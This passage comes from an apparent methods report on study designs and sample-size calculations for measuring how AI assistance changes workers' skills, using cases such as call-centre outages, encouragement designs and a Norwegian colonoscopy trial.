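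Unplanned interruptions avoid the problem of finding volunteers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at a call centre whose AI assistant sometimes failed. During these outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This suggests that they had learned something from it, and that any disruption from the outage was too small to cancel the gain. But they may also have become faster through experience on the job, so a comparison with workers who never had the assistant would still be useful.

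### Access, encouragement and heavy use

A staggered introduction works like Facebook's spread from college to college, except that the order is random. Managers may find this easier to accept than a permanent comparison group, because every workplace eventually gets the AI tool. But the comparison ends when the last workplace gets it. If five of 20 hospitals get the tool each quarter, the first group has it for only nine months before the last group does. That may be long enough to study deference, but it is probably too short to study a slow loss of skill. Staff at the waiting hospitals may also start using other AI tools.

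Workers who have access to AI do not always use it. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of more than 7,000 workers who had an AI assistant built into their software and used it in 41% of weeks on average. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, estimates the effects of access and actual use separately. AI made the service faster and improved customers' ratings, but did not improve an objective measure of quality based on whether customers had to try again.

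Encouragement designs depend on this difference between access and use. In the experiments that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes, the comparison group has no access to AI, which is hard to enforce outside a laboratory. An encouragement design lets everyone do as they like, but gives a random half of them a reason to use AI more. The effect of use is then:

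effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in share using AI

Suppose 60% of the encouraged group uses AI and 40% of the other group does. On a later test taken without AI, the encouraged group averages 69 and the other group averages 70. The encouragement raised AI use by 20 percentage points and lowered the average score by 1 point, so the estimated effect of use is −1 / 0.2, or −5 points. This estimate applies only to the fifth of people who used AI because of the encouragement, not to those who would have used it anyway. It also assumes that the encouragement affects the score only through AI use. If the encouragement were a training course that also taught people to check facts, that assumption would be false.

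As AI spreads, encouraging people to use it changes fewer people's behavior. If 90% of people already use AI and a free subscription raises that to 92%, a five-point effect on each new user would change the group's average by only a tenth of a point. Researchers could instead encourage people to use AI less, or to use it differently, such as by asking for hints before answers.

Comparing heavy with light users is the easiest design because it needs no experiment, but the results are easy to misread. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared 12,214 colonoscopies done with AI to 5,390 done without it. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of those with AI and 27.3% of those without, and the difference remained after adjustment for recorded characteristics of the patients and doctors. But some doctors may have switched the AI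 on mainly for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas.

In studies of skill, heavy users may have been struggling before they used AI. An earlier test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since someone whose memory has begun to fail may turn to AI for help and then score worse on the later test for reasons unrelated to AI.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as "heavy" use. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, but daily hours of use made no difference to the size of the reduction. A baseline that recorded only daily hours would have missed this pattern.

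### How many observations a change requires

All these designs need enough observations to tell a real change from luck. For the nurses whose rate of missed errors rises from 30% to 35%, the usual formula for the number needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two periods. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The square comes to 7.84, the brackets to 0.21 + 0.2275 = 0.4375, and the divisor to 0.0025, so n is about 1,372. Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 1,377, so a fair figure is about 1,375 nurses in 2027 and another 1,375 in 2030, if each nurse answers one question.

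| Change from 30% to | Observations needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 350 |
| 35% | About 1,375 |
| 32.5% | About 5,400 |
| 31% | About 33,000 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs. Encouragement designs therefore need large samples, because encouragement changes only some people's use of AI. If using AI raises a nurse's chance of missing an error by 5 percentage points, but the encouragement raises AI use by only 20 points, the two groups will differ by 1 point, and researchers would need about 33,000 nurses in each.

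A comparison group also adds to the cost. To show that the rate rose from 30% to 35% among nurses with AI but stayed at 30% among nurses without it, researchers need about 2,700 observations in each group in each period, or nearly 11,000 in all. They need only 2,750 to show that the rate rose. Much of the money in a study of causes therefore goes to measuring people whose skills AI is not supposed to have affected.

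The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which found no clear loss of skill, was designed to detect a change of exactly this size. Pedersen and colleagues wanted 80% power to detect a rise from 30% to 35% in how often endoscopists found polyps, and calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group. The number needed in each phase is 1,376, exactly twice that, so they may have taken it as the total for two phases. With 688, the power would be only about 50%. They later enlarged the trial to about 5,000 colonoscopies, but every group remained below 1,375.

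| Endoscopists | Colonoscopies before AI | With AI | After AI | Approximate chance of detecting a fall from 35% to 30%, before versus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 678 | 651 | 476 | 43% |
| Experienced | 1,075 | 1,088 | 1,045 | 69% |

If the less experienced endoscopists had really got worse by 5 points, the trial would probably have missed it. The last column is also calculated as if every colonoscopy were independent, which overstates the trial's ability to detect a change.

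### Clusters and repeated measurement

Colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 by different doctors. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is 0 if results from the same doctor are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all identical. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* gives the factor by which clustering raises the required sample:

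design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of observations per doctor. *Stent Omission after Ureteroscopy and Lithotripsy (SOUL)*, the plan for a trial in urology, cites a usual range of 0.01 to 0.05. That looks small, but it matters a great deal when each doctor contributes many cases. The six experienced Norwegians had detection rates between 12% and 37% in the first phase, which implies an ICC of roughly 0.03.

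With an ICC of 0.03 and 100 colonoscopies per doctor, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.03 = 3.97. This raises the requirement from 1,375 colonoscopies per period to about 5,460, performed by 55 doctors. With 20 colonoscopies per doctor, the requirement is only about 2,160, but 108 doctors have to perform them. Adding doctors helps more than adding colonoscopies per doctor, which hardly helps at all beyond some point. At this ICC, 13 doctors can't provide more information than about 430 independent colonoscopies would, however many they perform.

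These figures assume that different doctors take part in each period. When the same doctors take part in both, as in Norway, the lasting differences between them cancel out, because a doctor who always finds many polyps raises both averages. But some doctors improve while others get worse, and only including more doctors can average out those changes. One experienced Norwegian endoscopist went from 14% before AI to 28% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, three did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result for that group depends almost entirely on the other four.

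The saving is easier to calculate in a survey where each person answers one question per wave. If the correlation between people's answers in the two waves is r, researchers need roughly 1,375 × (1 − r) people. With a correlation of 0.5, about 690 people measured twice give the same precision as 2,750 people measured once. If half drop out, as in the Tübingen panel, researchers have to recruit about 1,380, still far fewer than 2,750. With a correlation near zero, returning to the same people saves nothing.

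### Starting early or waiting for better measures

There are good reasons to wait. Nobody has yet shown that laboratory tests of deference predict what people do at work. A poor question produces poor data every time it is repeated, and organisations are reluctant to abandon a long series even when they know its faults. An early study that is too small can also do harm, because funders may take a failure to detect a change as evidence that there was none.

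METR's experience shows that waiting can make it harder to recruit developers who will work without AI. Its first trial ended in June 2025 and its second began in August, and by the following February METR no longer trusted the design. The lower pay explains some of the problem, but METR attributes most of it to developers' rising expectations of AI. It also expects such trials to get more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort. A better way of timing tasks would not have brought back the developers who refused to take part.

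A small first wave also limits the changes that later waves can detect. If only 500 people take part in 2027 and the baseline is 30%, a 2030 wave of any size would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a change smaller than about 6 percentage points. Researchers can't add people to the first wave later, although they can improve the questions. With a fixed budget, it is therefore often better to start by asking many people a simple question than a few people an excellent one.

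An imperfect measure can still track change accurately if its error stays the same. A test that always makes people look 5 points more deferential than they are will still show a 10-point rise correctly. The error in an unsupervised skill test grows as more people cheat, so it makes sense to delay skill tests until there is money to supervise them. Researchers can also put off decisions about analysis, such as how to classify conversations or mark essays, as long as they collect the conversations and essays now.
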